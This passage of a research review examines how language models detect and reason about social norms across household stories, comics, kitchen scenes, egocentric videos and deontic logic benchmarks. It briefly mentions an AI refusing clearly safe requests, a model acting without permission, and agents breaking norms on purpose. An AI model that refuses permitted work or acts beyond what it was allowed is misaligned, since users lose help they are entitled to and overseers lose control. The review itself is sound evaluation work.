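The two calculations use different figures but give the same answer, so the published rates are consistent. The annotators found about 164 violations in 800 judgements, or roughly 21%. A detector that always answers "no" would be right in the other 636 cases.

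| Detector | Accuracy | Violations found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 86.4% | 80 of 164 | 25 of 636 |
| Mixtral | 80.5% | not published | not published |
| Always "no" | 79.5% | 0 of 164 | 0 of 636 |
| Llama 2 | 58.1% | 31 of 164 | 202 of 636 |

Accuracy is misleading here because it counts every correct answer equally, and most of the correct answers are easy "no"s. Mixtral's 80.5% amounts to only eight more correct answers than the detector that never reports anything, though it looks close to ChatGPT-4's 86.4%. Mixtral could have reached 80.5% either by finding many violations and raising almost as many false alarms, or by reporting very little.

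When ChatGPT-4 reported a violation, it was right about three times out of four. An agent that used it to decide whom to scold would accuse few innocent people but miss half the offenders. Llama 2's reports were right only 13% of the time, which is worse than picking cases at random, since 21% of all cases were violations.

Some of ChatGPT-4's misses were probably answers of "cannot be determined", which it gave often and which the scoring counted as "no". The difference matters for a monitoring agent, because it could respond to "cannot be determined" by asking someone. He et al. don't report how many of the 84 misses were of this kind.

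The kappa score gives a rough idea of how well a person would have done. With violations at 21%, a kappa of 0.68 means that any two annotators agreed on about 90% of their judgements. One of the three therefore disagreed with the other two about 15% of the time, and a typical annotator matched the majority in about 95% of cases. That figure is slightly too high, because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority. Even so, ChatGPT-4's 86% is closer to the 80% of a useless detector than to the annotators' 95%.

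### The phone, as a rule and as a prompt

The phone norm has one condition and one required action, so it looks easy to encode. Written over an event log, in the style of the event calculus rules for the fish auction, it might look like this:

```
1. violates(P, T) ←
       happens(ring, T), closest(P, T), ¬answers(P, T)

2. answers(P, T) ←
       happens(pick_up(P), U), T < U ≤ T + limit

3. closest(P, T) ←
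       distance(P, T, D), ¬nearer(D, T)

4. nearer(D, T) ←
       distance(Q, T, E), E < D

5. distance(P, T, D) ←
       holdsAt(location(P) = R, T),
       holdsAt(location(phone) = S, T),
       steps(R, S, D)
```

Here ¬ means the program can't prove the statement. Under rule 1, a person violates the norm if the phone rings at time *T*, they are the closest person to it, and they don't answer. Rule 2 sets a time limit for answering. Rules 3 and 4 define the closest person as one with nobody nearer, and rule 5 gives the number of steps between that person's room and the phone's.

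In the example story that He and colleagues print, the phone first rings at the tenth event. The whole family started in the living room, where the phone is. Alexander is now in the sunroom. Peter has left the study and Emily has left the sunroom, but the log doesn't record where either of them went. The story never mentions Ann, who is seven, so she must still be in the living room. If the programmer assumes that people who leave a room end up in a hallway, Ann is the closest to the phone. Nobody answers, so the program reports a violation by Ann.

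Perhaps the parents want Ann to answer the phone, or perhaps the rule needs an exception for children. The rule also fails when two people are equally close to the phone. If Emily had returned to the living room and answered, the program would still report Ann for not answering.

The prompt contains the norm as an English sentence, and it leaves most of these questions to the model.

| What the verdict depends on | In the rules | In the prompt |
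|---|---|---|
| Who is in the house | a list of people | four names, and a statement that nobody else is there |
| Where everyone starts | a fact for each person | "in the living room, alongside a phone" |
| Where people go when they leave a room | a convention that the programmer chooses | nothing; the model has to guess |
| How far apart the rooms are | a table of distances | nothing; there is no floor plan |
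| What counts as answering | an event called `pick_up` | any wording the model recognises |
| How soon someone must answer | a number | nothing |
| Events that the log leaves out | ¬ treats them as not having happened | a sentence with the same effect |

The prompt is much quicker to write than the rules, and it would still work if a story said that Emily "grabbed the receiver". But someone writing the prompt can easily overlook the missing distances, which a programmer writing the rules can't avoid noticing. The model may then fill them in differently from one story to the next. He et al. found that Llama 2 wrongly inferred that rooms such as the kitchen had crawl spaces, and they suspect that the missing floor plan hurt performance.

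A program could also find the violations in these stories with a much shorter rule, by reporting one in every story that contains the words "Phone rang" and in no others. The grammar has no action for answering a phone, and none of the three changes to it added one. Since the prompt states that unmentioned events didn't happen, nobody ever answers, so it doesn't matter who was closest.

If the annotators read the stories this literally, that one-line program would have scored 100% on the phone norm. All three language models scored about 70%. Almost always answering "no" would have given them that score if the annotators had found violations in about 24 of the 80 stories, but the paper doesn't break down the verdicts by norm. The annotators may instead have excused a ring when everyone was at the other end of the house, in which case the program would have lost points too.

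### Citric acid

An event log cannot show whether a tomato contains citric acid. A symbolic program needs a fact such as `contains(tomato, citric_acid)`, which someone has to enter for every fruit and vegetable. A language model may have learned this from its training text. Norms that depend on such facts are the best argument for using a language model, yet ChatGPT-4 scored only 71% on this norm, and the other two models scored 51%. He and colleagues suggest that few texts on the internet discuss, for example, whether beetroot contains citric acid.

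However, the score is hard to interpret because many fruits and vegetables contain at least a little citric acid, and someone has to decide how much is enough. The annotators were computing students, not food chemists, so a model could have lost points for answers that were more accurate than theirs.

The prompt also contains a contradiction. It states that the family is breaking no norms at the start. But none of the actions in the grammar brings food into the house, so any tomato must have been there from the beginning. If tomatoes count, the family was already in violation. A solver based on classical logic could derive anything from this, just as it could from Chisholm's sentences. A language model still produces an answer, and the annotators presumably ignored the problem.

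In this test world, even citric acid would be easy to handle symbolically. The generator draws on a fixed list of objects, so a programmer could look up which fruits and vegetables contain it in an afternoon. This wouldn't work in a real kitchen, where someone might bring home a food that isn't on the list, such as chutney.

### A test in a simplified world

He and colleagues criticise earlier research for relying on simple, static domains, but their stories come from a symbolic generator with only a few actions. "Emily entered the study" matches the formula `enter(emily, study)` almost word for word. The models never had to recognise an action from a picture or a vague description, so the experiment provides little evidence about the grounding problem that limited the agents in the park and the restaurant.

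Nematzadeh and colleagues kept the language simple to isolate reasoning from fluency. They warned that success on "toy tasks" like theirs isn't enough to show that a model can reason. All four of their models did worse when random sentences interrupted the story, and one fell from 94% to 77%. In the household stories, He and colleagues added more such interruptions but didn't measure their effect separately, and they don't report whether longer stories were harder.

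The interleaving seems to have made some objects change location without explanation. In the printed example, Emily moves a tomato to a white crate. Twelve events later, it is in a green refrigerator, though nobody has moved it back. A fork and a clock also change location without explanation. In the original stories, a sentence such as "The milk is in the fridge" comes before anyone moves the milk, so the interleaving probably put some of these sentences after the moves they originally preceded. A reader then has to decide where the tomato is, which may explain some of the errors on the refrigerator norm.

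One advantage of a generated world is that the program writing the story can also track where everyone is and calculate the right answers, but the study didn't use this. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) tracks the state of the world throughout each story to calculate the answers to questions about what characters know and believe. The same method could have determined whether someone entered an occupied bathroom, without asking students.

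It would also have provided most of what a logic-based detector needs. He and colleagues left the comparison with such a detector to future work, so their results show how far the models agreed with people, but not whether the models did better than the methods they might replace.

### What later studies found

No one seems to have published a rerun of the 80 stories with newer models. In 2026, Chowdhury and colleagues, from the same group, tested newer models on different stories and on comic strips. Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues reviewed 35 studies in *Norm mining, identification, and detection* (2026) and still list integrating language models as a direction for future research.

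*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), by another group, comes closest to the missing comparison. Language-model agents delivered packages by truck, cooked meals in a text-based game and carried out simple science experiments, all under constraints on the order of events, such as one package having to arrive before another. The agents sometimes broke these constraints, and the researchers compared ways of finding the violations in the logs.

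Some of the methods used a language model as a judge that read the log and the constraints in English. In the researchers' own method, TRAC, a language model only labels what is true at each step, and a program checks the labels against a formula in linear temporal logic. After each step, the program rewrites the formula to state what still has to happen. Suppose the phone norm required someone to pick up within three events. After a ring, the formula would require a pick-up within the next three events. If nobody picked up, the limit would drop to two events, then one, and then the program would report a violation. If the norm required only that someone pick up eventually, the program would never report a violation, because someone could still pick up later.

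Alamdari and colleagues scored each method by F1, which combines the share of violations found with the share of reported violations that are real. A judge that always answers "no" scores zero. ChatGPT-4's results on the household stories come to an F1 of about 0.6 out of 1. TRAC scored highest in all three settings, and with a small model as the labeller it beat the largest models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judges a perfect list of what was true at each step didn't reliably help them, so their main difficulty seems to have been combining events over time rather than recognising them.

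The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the researchers computed the right answers by running TRAC with perfect labels. A judge could therefore be marked wrong for a defensible reading of a constraint's English version. All the constraints could also be written in temporal logic, and people translated the ones for the cooking and science settings by hand. Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC never wrongly reports a violation, but the proof assumes perfect labels, which a language model doesn't produce.

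They also ran a simpler experiment with artificial logs of random shapes, colours and animals. The task was to detect whether one event occurred and another followed later. Half the logs satisfied the constraint, so always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. Smaller models began to lose accuracy when the two events were about ten steps apart, and fell to near chance as the gap grew. The best models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but they too were less accurate when the constraint was more complex. Accuracy also fell as the number of constraints in a prompt rose from 1 to 20. The household prompts combined ten norms with up to 30 events, which may have been especially hard for a model as small as Llama 2.

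Applying language models to real conversations brings back the problem of defining a violation. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for finding violations of a platform's eight rules in chatbot transcripts. Much of the prompt deals with borderline cases. A poor answer alone isn't a violation, but an unjustified refusal can be if the user's request was clearly safe. Deciding how soon someone must answer the phone also means defining a violation, but the result there is a number instead of a paragraph of English.

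Even a perfect detector might not be enough to decide whom to punish. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) welcome the idea of monitoring norms with language models but argue that agents should sometimes break norms on purpose. A driverless taxi that speeds because its passenger is having a medical emergency breaks the same speed limit as one that speeds to save time. Slavkovik and colleagues want the authorities to waive the fine in an emergency, and to record civil disobedience, but not trolling, as a sign that the norm may need reform. A monitor can't make these distinctions without the agent's reasons. If Emily let the phone ring because Alexander was climbing into a crawl space, a log of who entered which room would not include her reason.

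## Comic strips and household objects: norms in images and physical settings

The models read the household stories as plain sentences that named every action, but a robot would have to work from what its camera shows. Chowdhury and colleagues came closer to this by giving five multimodal models the same 30 short stories twice, as text and as four-panel comics. The models answered 95.33% of the questions correctly for the text and 83.58% for the comics. Scores were much lower on two other tests, set in kitchens, libraries and first-person videos.

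### Thirty stories, told twice

The stories cover five norms: knock before entering a room, don't litter in the park, keep your place in a queue, be punctual, and offer your seat to elderly people. Each norm has six variants. In two, someone follows the norm, with or without praise. In three, someone breaks it, and a bystander does nothing, gives gentle advice or scolds. In the sixth, a bystander scolds both the offender and the people who did not object.

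For each story, the models had to state the norm and whom it applied to, then answer six yes/no questions: whether someone followed the norm at the beginning, whether someone broke it, whether anyone praised, advised or scolded, and whether a punisher also punished people who had failed to punish. For a comic, they first had to write out the story they saw in the pictures.

| Model | Text | Comics |
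|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 97.5% | 85.41% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 76.66% |
| Average of all five | 95.33% | 83.58% |

Each model gave 240 answers per format. GPT-4o made three mistakes on the text and 18 on the comics. Its lead over Qwen, which is free to use, was not statistically significant.

Praise is much easier to recognise in the text stories than in the comics. The text of the littering story with praise states that James offers "a meaningful gesture of praise", and one of the questions is whether anyone praises the good behaviour. The text gives the model the sanction as a ready-made symbol, as the simulated park did, whereas in the comic the model has to recognise approval in a drawn face or hand. The praise variant was the second hardest in the comics, and Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble recognising the praise.

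### How far "no" gets a model

Most of the correct answers are "no", as in the household stories. The following count for the six yes/no questions comes from the paper's list of what each variant contains.

| Variant | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Norm followed, no reaction | 1 | 5 |
| Norm followed, praise | 2 | 4 |
| Norm broken, no reaction | 1 | 5 |
| Norm broken, gentle advice | 2 | 4 |
| Norm broken, scolding | 2 | 4 |
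| Norm broken, scolding of offender and bystanders | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **11** | **25** |

The count is the same for all five norms, so 125 of the 180 answers (69%) are "no". A program that names the norm and its subject correctly and answers "no" to everything else would get 37 of every 48 answers right (77%), slightly more than Llama 4 Maverick scored on the comics. If it always answered "yes" to the question about a violation at the beginning, it would reach 81%, less than three points below the average for the comics. The text scores are far above 81%, so the models were clearly using the content of the stories there.

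### Scolding a bystander

The models did worst on the variant with a metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms. Their median accuracy on it was 75% across text and comics, compared with 95.8% for the other stories about violations and 90.6% for stories in which someone followed the norm.

Chowdhury and colleagues attribute this to the three levels at which a model has to read the story. Suppose Emma drops her cup and James scolds her. He then turns to Noah, who was sitting nearby and kept quiet, and scolds him too. A reader has to work out that:

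1. Emma broke the norm against littering.
2. James punished her for it.
3. Noah saw the offence and didn't punish it, which is why James is now scolding him.

A reader who misses the third level may think that Noah also dropped something. Noah's offence is that he stayed silent, and an omission, like the missing tip in the restaurant, is hard to draw. A comic can show James pointing angrily at Noah, but the earlier picture of Noah saying nothing looks like any other picture of a man on a bench. A symbolic program would need little more than one extra rule to handle the third level, provided that somebody had already labelled who saw what and who scolded whom.

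The result is less certain than it appears from the medians. Only five of the 30 stories contain a metanorm. The models did significantly worse on these than on the other violation stories, but the difference from the compliance stories was not significant. The metanorm stories also have the most questions whose correct answer is "yes", and they are the only stories where this is the correct answer to the question about punishing non-punishers. A model that tends to answer "no" would therefore do worst on these stories even if it had no trouble with the three levels. Asking the question in reverse (did the silent bystanders escape punishment?) would help separate the two explanations.

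### GPT-4o as author, illustrator and candidate

GPT-4o wrote the stories, turned each one into a description of four scenes, and drew the comics. Chowdhury and colleagues edited a handful of the comics for coherence. GPT-4o then scored highest in the test. To check whether it had benefited from interpreting its own pictures, they had another image generator, Seedream 4.0, draw the six littering comics. The models performed much as before and GPT-4o was again the best, so they concluded that they had ruled out bias. Six comics about one norm are too few to support that conclusion, especially since the models handled that norm comparatively well. The check also doesn't address possible bias in the text scores, since GPT-4o wrote all the stories.

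Two of the paper's three authors agreed on the correct answers. One outsider then answered the questions about knocking, and another answered the questions about queueing. For the text, they matched the authors on 100% and 97.91% of the answers, and for the comics, both matched on 95.83%. Each outsider differed from the authors on at most two of 48 answers in each format, so people could read these comics. GPT-4o's text score is about as good as theirs.

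Nobody outside the team checked the other three norms, including seat-offering, which seems to have been the hardest to understand from pictures. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the comics may not have depicted it well. They also found that a few comics supported a different story, such as one about politeness. A model that described that other story could lose points for a reasonable interpretation.

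All five norms are also very familiar, so a model can name them without working them out from anyone's reaction. The test therefore measures whether models recognise well-known norms in simple stories, which a household robot would need to do, but it provides little evidence of how they handle unfamiliar ones.

### Which mug?

People often rely on norms without mentioning them. Suppose someone in a shared kitchen asks for a mug, and one clean mug and two with leftover coffee are within reach. They want the clean one if they are about to serve drinks, but probably mean a dirty one if they are cleaning up after an event. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called SNIC (Situated Norms in Context), built from requests like this.

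SNIC contains 9,000 questions, 1,000 for each of seven norms and two conflicts between norms. A short text describes the setting, the task and five to eight objects with properties such as "clean", "dirty" or "decorative". The model has to identify the object the speaker means. In 4,000 questions, the speaker says only "pick it up".

The researchers tested twelve models with three types of prompt. The first contained the description of the scene. The second added the same scene as Prolog facts, such as `property(obj2, clean)`. The third also listed the norms.

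| Model | Description | With Prolog facts | With Prolog facts and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3 (3B) | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 45% | 44% | 71% |

On average, the Prolog facts made almost no difference. The models received them only as extra text, and no solver processed them. A solver would probably do very well here, because a program generated the questions from templates that determine the right answers. Someone could write a rule for each of the nine categories and get nearly every question right. GPT-4.1 came close to that accuracy when given the list of norms, but a person had supplied the list, and language models were supposed to make that work unnecessary.

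Abrams and colleagues conclude that even the strongest models struggle to identify and apply norms consistently, particularly when the norms are implicit, underspecified or in conflict. The evidence about implicit norms is clear, since most of the models improved greatly when the prompt stated them. For conflicts, the researchers compared scores across categories and found that models good at picking clean cooking tools tended to be bad at putting hazards before dirty items when tidying. They infer that the models keep to one order of priority even where safety should come before tidiness. A correlation across twelve models is only indirect evidence for this, because it doesn't show how any one model decides.

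People had trouble with the conflicts too. The researchers wrote 120 scenes and asked 210 participants which object the speaker meant, letting them tick more than one. They kept the 51 scenes in which the expected object got or tied for the most votes, and based all 9,000 questions on these. Even in the scenes they kept, participants ticked only the expected object in about half of the 460 answers. They ticked it along with others in 34% and left it out in 16%.

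Agreement was lowest for a conflict about tidying a library, where the robot should remove dirty items from the floor before it deals with books. Only 31% of the answers named the expected object and no other. One participant assumed that tidying referred to the library's books and chose a dictionary. If participants had been limited to one object, they would have scored between 50% and 84% on the 51 scenes. GPT-4.1's 57% may therefore be close to human performance, although Abrams and colleagues measured it on the larger set of generated scenes.

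### A boot in the mud

Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *EgoNormia*, used real recordings from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. In one example, the wearer's hiking companion has a boot stuck in mud, and the model has to choose what the wearer should do next:

- step into the mud and help pull the boot out
- keep a distance and offer encouragement
- go to dry ground and let the companion hold on to them
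- step back and find another route
- none of these

The expected answer is the third, which helps the companion without getting a second person stuck. The model must also choose the best reason from a list of five, and the main score counts only questions where both choices are right.

The test has 1,853 questions about 1,077 videos. A model generated the possible answers, and at least two people checked each question. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer without the video.

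| | All questions | 200 questions on which five people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.9% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| Always the same option | 25.3% | 25.3% |

Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' explanations for 100 representative questions and attributed more than 70% of the errors to poor reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperception. However, the models received no sound and only one frame per second, with the frames combined into a single image. When the woman in the park calls out "Oh, brilliant!", a model would receive neither her words nor her tone.

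Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, asked people to review the expected answers. The reviewers often disagreed with them, mainly because the answers gave too little weight to safety and coordination. For a clip of someone mowing a lawn, for example, the expected action was about cleaning up later rather than mowing safely. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore have been defensible.

### Why the scores are so far apart

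GPT-4o scored 92.5% on the comics and 39.8% on the videos, so differences between models cannot explain the gap. The tests themselves differ in several ways.

| | Comics | SNIC | EgoNormia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | four drawn panels | a list of objects in words | frames from a real video |
| Does the question mention a norm? | yes | no | it asks for the most appropriate action |
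| Score without looking at the scene | 75% on the yes/no questions, by giving each one its commoner answer | 20% at most, by guessing | about 25% |
| Agreement among people | about 96% in the two scenarios checked | 50% to 84% | 92.4%, but disputed |
| Best score | 92.5% | 57.0% | 53.9% |

Guessing accounts for part of the difference. How the researchers selected the questions probably matters too, because the comics tell simple stories that a model wrote around one norm, whereas EgoNormia concentrates on situations where norms conflict.

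The comics questions also prompt the models to look for a norm. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a prompt matters. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro first-person views of 550 simulated scenes, each with an ordinary goal, such as crossing a road. The model could reach the goal either by following a norm (using the crosswalk) or by violating it. Across the three models, the plans reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in 24.7%. Naming the norm's broad category, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%.

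With Gemini 3 Pro, the researchers also tried adding other kinds of information:

| Added to the prompt | Reached the goal | Followed the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| Five general norms retrieved from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| A description of the relevant objects, without the norm | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% |

Pointing out the relevant objects worked almost as well as stating the rule, so Gemini often seems to have known the norm without connecting it to the scene. This is another part of the grounding problem, because a model can recognise a used plate without treating it as a reason to act. EgoNormia's error analysis would probably classify this as poor reasoning rather than misperception. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the people who wrote the descriptions chose details with the norm in mind, which was itself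 a hint, while nobody checked that the five norms from NormBank suited the scene.

Some of the expected behaviour is also debatable. The norms required the models to wash used dishes and return shared objects, but without a cue, none of the three ever did either. A planner that does only what the user asks will fail these tasks. But acting without permission was one of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, so developers have to decide which unrequested actions they want.

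### Newer models and invented norms

There seem to be no published scores for 2026 models on the comics, SNIC or EgoNormia. The closest results come from newer tests such as NormAct and NoRA. NoRA uses the same kind of video as EgoNormia, but instead of choosing from a list of answers, a model has to propose actions and link each one to visible facts and reasons. GPT-5.4 scored 0.55 out of 1 for matching human annotations of 190 clips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.47. The twelve models in the main test usually had more trouble connecting an action to the right reasons than finding a plausible action. People also disagreed more about actions than reasons. Two annotators who worked independently on 20 clips reached an agreement of 0.61 on the best action and 0.91 on the reasons.

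Familiar norms are a problem in all these tests. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 50 invented, arbitrary norms, such as queueing in a zigzag or claiming seats in a set order. The model controls a newcomer on a grid that represents a café, shop or similar place. It has 200 steps to infer the norm from what others do and from a red X that marks anyone who violates it. The model then attempts new tasks, and succeeds at a task only if it completes it without a violation.

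Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the prompt stated the norm, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90.7%, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm. People reached 88%, but this figure overstates typical human performance because it uses only the best participant's result for each norm, out of four participants on average.

The red X makes the sanction as easy to recognise as in the simulated park, but the models still learned poorly from it. Their beliefs about the norm improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all when others complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without any sanction, but revised this belief only after being penalised itself. The Bayesian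 learner at the flower bed instead learned most from people who complied, but it started with a list of candidate norms, whereas the language models had to come up with their own.

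## Tests of deontic inference: do language models draw valid conclusions?

The comics and videos required models to find a norm in a scene. It should be easier to draw conclusions from a norm already stated in a sentence. For example, if visitors must take their rubbish home, then they are permitted to take it home. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave five models 640 inferences of this kind. GPT-4o did best, with 84.22% correct when the prompt contained no examples. However, the answers the researchers counted as correct differ from standard deontic logic (SDL) on a quarter of the problems, so the score partly depends on their choice of logic.

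### Eleven patterns

Each problem has a premise and a conclusion, and the model must decide whether the conclusion follows. Eight of the eleven patterns come from the square of obligatory, permissible, forbidden and omissible. The other three concern the word "or". Two of them are free choice permission in each direction, and the third is Ross's step from a duty to mail a letter to a duty to mail it or burn it.

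Ozeki and colleagues wrote a template for each pattern, had Gemini 1.5 Pro fill in the content, and corrected the results by hand. They varied the wording, for example by expressing permission as "acceptable" or "allowed". The content either agreed with common sense, contradicted it ("It is not obligatory to care for your children") or used made-up words.

They also tried three prompts. The plain prompt contained only the instruction and the problem, another added one solved example of each pattern, and the last asked the model to think step by step. GPT-4o scored 84.22% with the plain prompt, 97.03% with examples and 85.31% when asked to think step by step. With the plain prompt, the other models (GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and two sizes of Llama 3) scored between 70% and 83%.

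The table below gives GPT-4o's scores by pattern. It swaps the paper's two free choice columns because their printed order contradicts the paper's text and its example of an error.

| Inference | Researchers' answer | SDL's answer | Plain | Examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not obligatory, so permitted not to | follows | follows | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Permitted not to, so not obligatory | follows | follows | 100% | 100% | 95% |
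| Not permitted, so obligatory not to | follows | follows | 72% | 90% | 32% |
| Obligatory, so permitted | follows | follows | 57% | 82% | 78% |
| Not permitted, so not obligatory | follows | follows | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Three fallacies, such as "permitted, so obligatory" | doesn't follow | doesn't follow | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| May do A or B, so may do A | follows | doesn't follow | 90% | 100% | 100% |
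| May do A, so may do A or B | doesn't follow | follows | 57% | 100% | 63% |
| Must do A, so must do A or B | doesn't follow | follows | 40% | 100% | 100% |

### Choosing a logic

For the three patterns with "or", which make up 160 of the 640 problems, the researchers based the correct answers on everyday intuition instead of SDL. A program that applied SDL perfectly would therefore score 75%, nine points below GPT-4o with the plain prompt. If we mark GPT-4o's answers by SDL, its score falls from 84% to 77% with the plain prompt, and from 97% to 72% with examples.

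The solved examples showed the model which answers the researchers wanted. One example was Ross's letter, marked as an invalid inference. GPT-4o got 82 more problems right with the examples than without them, and 56 of those were in the patterns with "or".

Logicians haven't agreed on a deontic logic, so any benchmark of this kind has to pick one. The researchers had good reasons for their choice, but the scores on any such benchmark partly measure agreement with the logic it uses. On the eight patterns where SDL and the researchers agree, GPT-4o scored 91% with the plain prompt, 96% with examples and 85% when asked to reason step by step.

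The extra patterns also affect a comparison between norms and beliefs. Ozeki and colleagues tested the same eight patterns with certainty and possibility in place of obligation and permission, and concluded that norms were harder for models in this task. GPT-4o scored 94% on certainty and 84% on norms, but the certainty problems have no counterpart to the patterns with "or". Without those patterns, GPT-4o scored 91% on norms, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better on norms (87%) than on certainty (85%).

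Content made a larger difference. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 94.0% on problems that agree with common sense and 72.27% on those that contradict it, though content doesn't affect whether a conclusion follows. People show the same tendency. Ross's inference accounts for some of the gap, because the benchmark contains no version of it that agrees with common sense. Without it, the scores are 94% and 77%. The paper describes Phi-4 as an exception that did best on content contradicting common sense, but its detailed results show the opposite, so the summary table probably has two columns swapped.

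This weakness matters because designers most need to state the norms that common sense doesn't supply, like the ban on citric acid in the household stories.

### "Obligatory, so permitted"

If something is obligatory, it is permitted. The contrapositive is that if something is not permitted, it is not obligatory. The two statements are logically equivalent, so accepting one and rejecting the other is inconsistent. With the plain prompt, all five models accepted the version with "not" more often.

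| Model | Obligatory, so permitted | Not permitted, so not obligatory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 82% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 38% | 87% |
| Phi-4 | 68% | 93% |

Ozeki and colleagues trace the inconsistency largely to the way the problems express permission. One of their five phrasings is "you can choose to". In one problem, the premise is "You must take care of your health" and the conclusion is "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o rejected the inference because a choice implies freedom to decide otherwise. A careful human reader might reject it for the same reason, but the answer counted as an error.

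The paper doesn't break down the scores by phrasing. If the five phrasings are equally common, a model that rejected every "can choose to" and made no other errors would score 80%. GPT-4o scored 82% with examples and 78% with the step-by-step prompt, and Llama 3.3 scored between 80% and 82% with all three prompts, so most of these errors may come from that one phrase. On the same assumption, the phrase alone can't explain GPT-4o's 57% with the plain prompt, because at least 14 of the 26 errors would involve other phrasings.

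Even "you may" often suggests a choice. A host who says "you may leave" normally means that you may also stay. In a later study, the same researchers list the step from "you may" to "you may also not" as acceptable in everyday reasoning. But combined with "obligatory, so permitted", it leads from "you must pay" to "you may pay" and then to "you may also not pay", which is absurd. The first step uses "may" as SDL does, to mean only that nothing forbids the act, while the second uses it as the host does, to mean that the act is optional.

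English also treats the negative differently, since "you may" suggests a choice but "you may not" forbids. A person could therefore give the same pair of answers as the models without being confused, so the inconsistency is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than it seems.

The inference from "not permitted" to "obligatory not to" provides better evidence. SDL treats the two as equivalent, and in ordinary English someone who isn't permitted to litter has a duty not to. GPT-4o accepted this inference in 72% of problems with the plain prompt, but in only 32% when it reasoned step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, it never accepted the inference when the content contradicted common sense. "You cannot choose to" is only one of the five phrasings here, so it can't account for most of the errors. Ozeki and colleagues found more generally that step-by-step reasoning could introduce mistakes.

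The benchmark also includes 480 arguments with two premises. In one, Mia must submit assignments if she is a first-year student, and she isn't one, so she isn't required to submit them. This is a fallacy, because another rule might require it. An agent that accepted such arguments would conclude it had no obligation whenever a single rule didn't apply. GPT-4o scored 78% on these arguments with the plain prompt, 92% when given examples and 86% when prompted to reason step by step. According to Ozeki and colleagues, the presence of negation affected difficulty more than whether the argument was valid. However, the paper's detailed table prints identical columns for two different fallacies, so its scores for individual patterns are unreliable.

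### Reasoning models prefer the textbook

None of the five models was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models, including gpt-oss-120b and a version of Qwen3, and three ordinary ones. They used 200 new problems and gave each pattern two labels, one for everyday reasoning and one for formal logic, which made the choice of logic explicit.

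The reasoning models were almost perfect when the two labels agreed, and tended to follow formal logic when the labels conflicted. On Ross's inference, every model gave the everyday answer less than half the time.

One Qwen3 reasoning model started from the fact that the Eiffel Tower is not in London. It concluded that if the tower is in London, then Socrates was born in Greece. This inference is valid for the material conditional, which caused similar trouble in the translations of Chisholm's sentences. An ordinary Qwen3 model, prompted to think step by step, rejected the inference from a duty to recycle plastic to a duty to recycle it or burn it at home, on the grounds that the premise doesn't make burning acceptable.

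Telling the models which kind of reasoning to use helped only partly, and it worked much better for formal logic than for everyday reasoning. The researchers subtracted each model's rate of everyday answers from its rate of formal ones, giving a score from −1 to 1. When the prompt asked for everyday reasoning, no model scored below about −0.65, and the two gpt-oss models stayed near 0, so they followed each standard about equally often. A reasoning model could therefore apply logic more reliably than GPT-4o and still lose points on the 2025 benchmark, which marks SDL's answer to Ross's inference as wrong.

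There seem to be no published results for the 2026 frontier models on either benchmark. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on a related problem, reasoning with rules that depend on one another through negation. For example, Emma is exempt from a fee unless Noah is, and Noah is exempt unless Emma is. Logicians have several conventions for such rules. When the prompt didn't specify one, two frontier models agreed on all 120 problems, so they seem to share a default.

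### The word "must"

Adding a word such as "must" can also change whether a model classifies a sentence as deontic. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) produced versions of about 440 everyday sentences with and without "must", "should", "ought to" or "have to". In one sentence, a parent puts extra protein powder in a daughter's shake after her run, and in the altered version the parent *ought to* do so. The researchers asked models to judge from context and meaning whether each sentence was deontic. GPT-4o classified 2% of the sentences without a keyword as deontic and 98% of those with one. Five other models classified between 54% and 96% of the sentences with keywords as deontic.

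People react to these words too, but less strongly. A hundred participants rated how clearly a selection of sentences implied an obligation. Adding "must" to everyday sentences raised the participants' average rating from 1.90 to 3.33 and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90. The numbers are only roughly comparable, because people used a scale from 1 to 5 and GPT-4o's scale started at 0.

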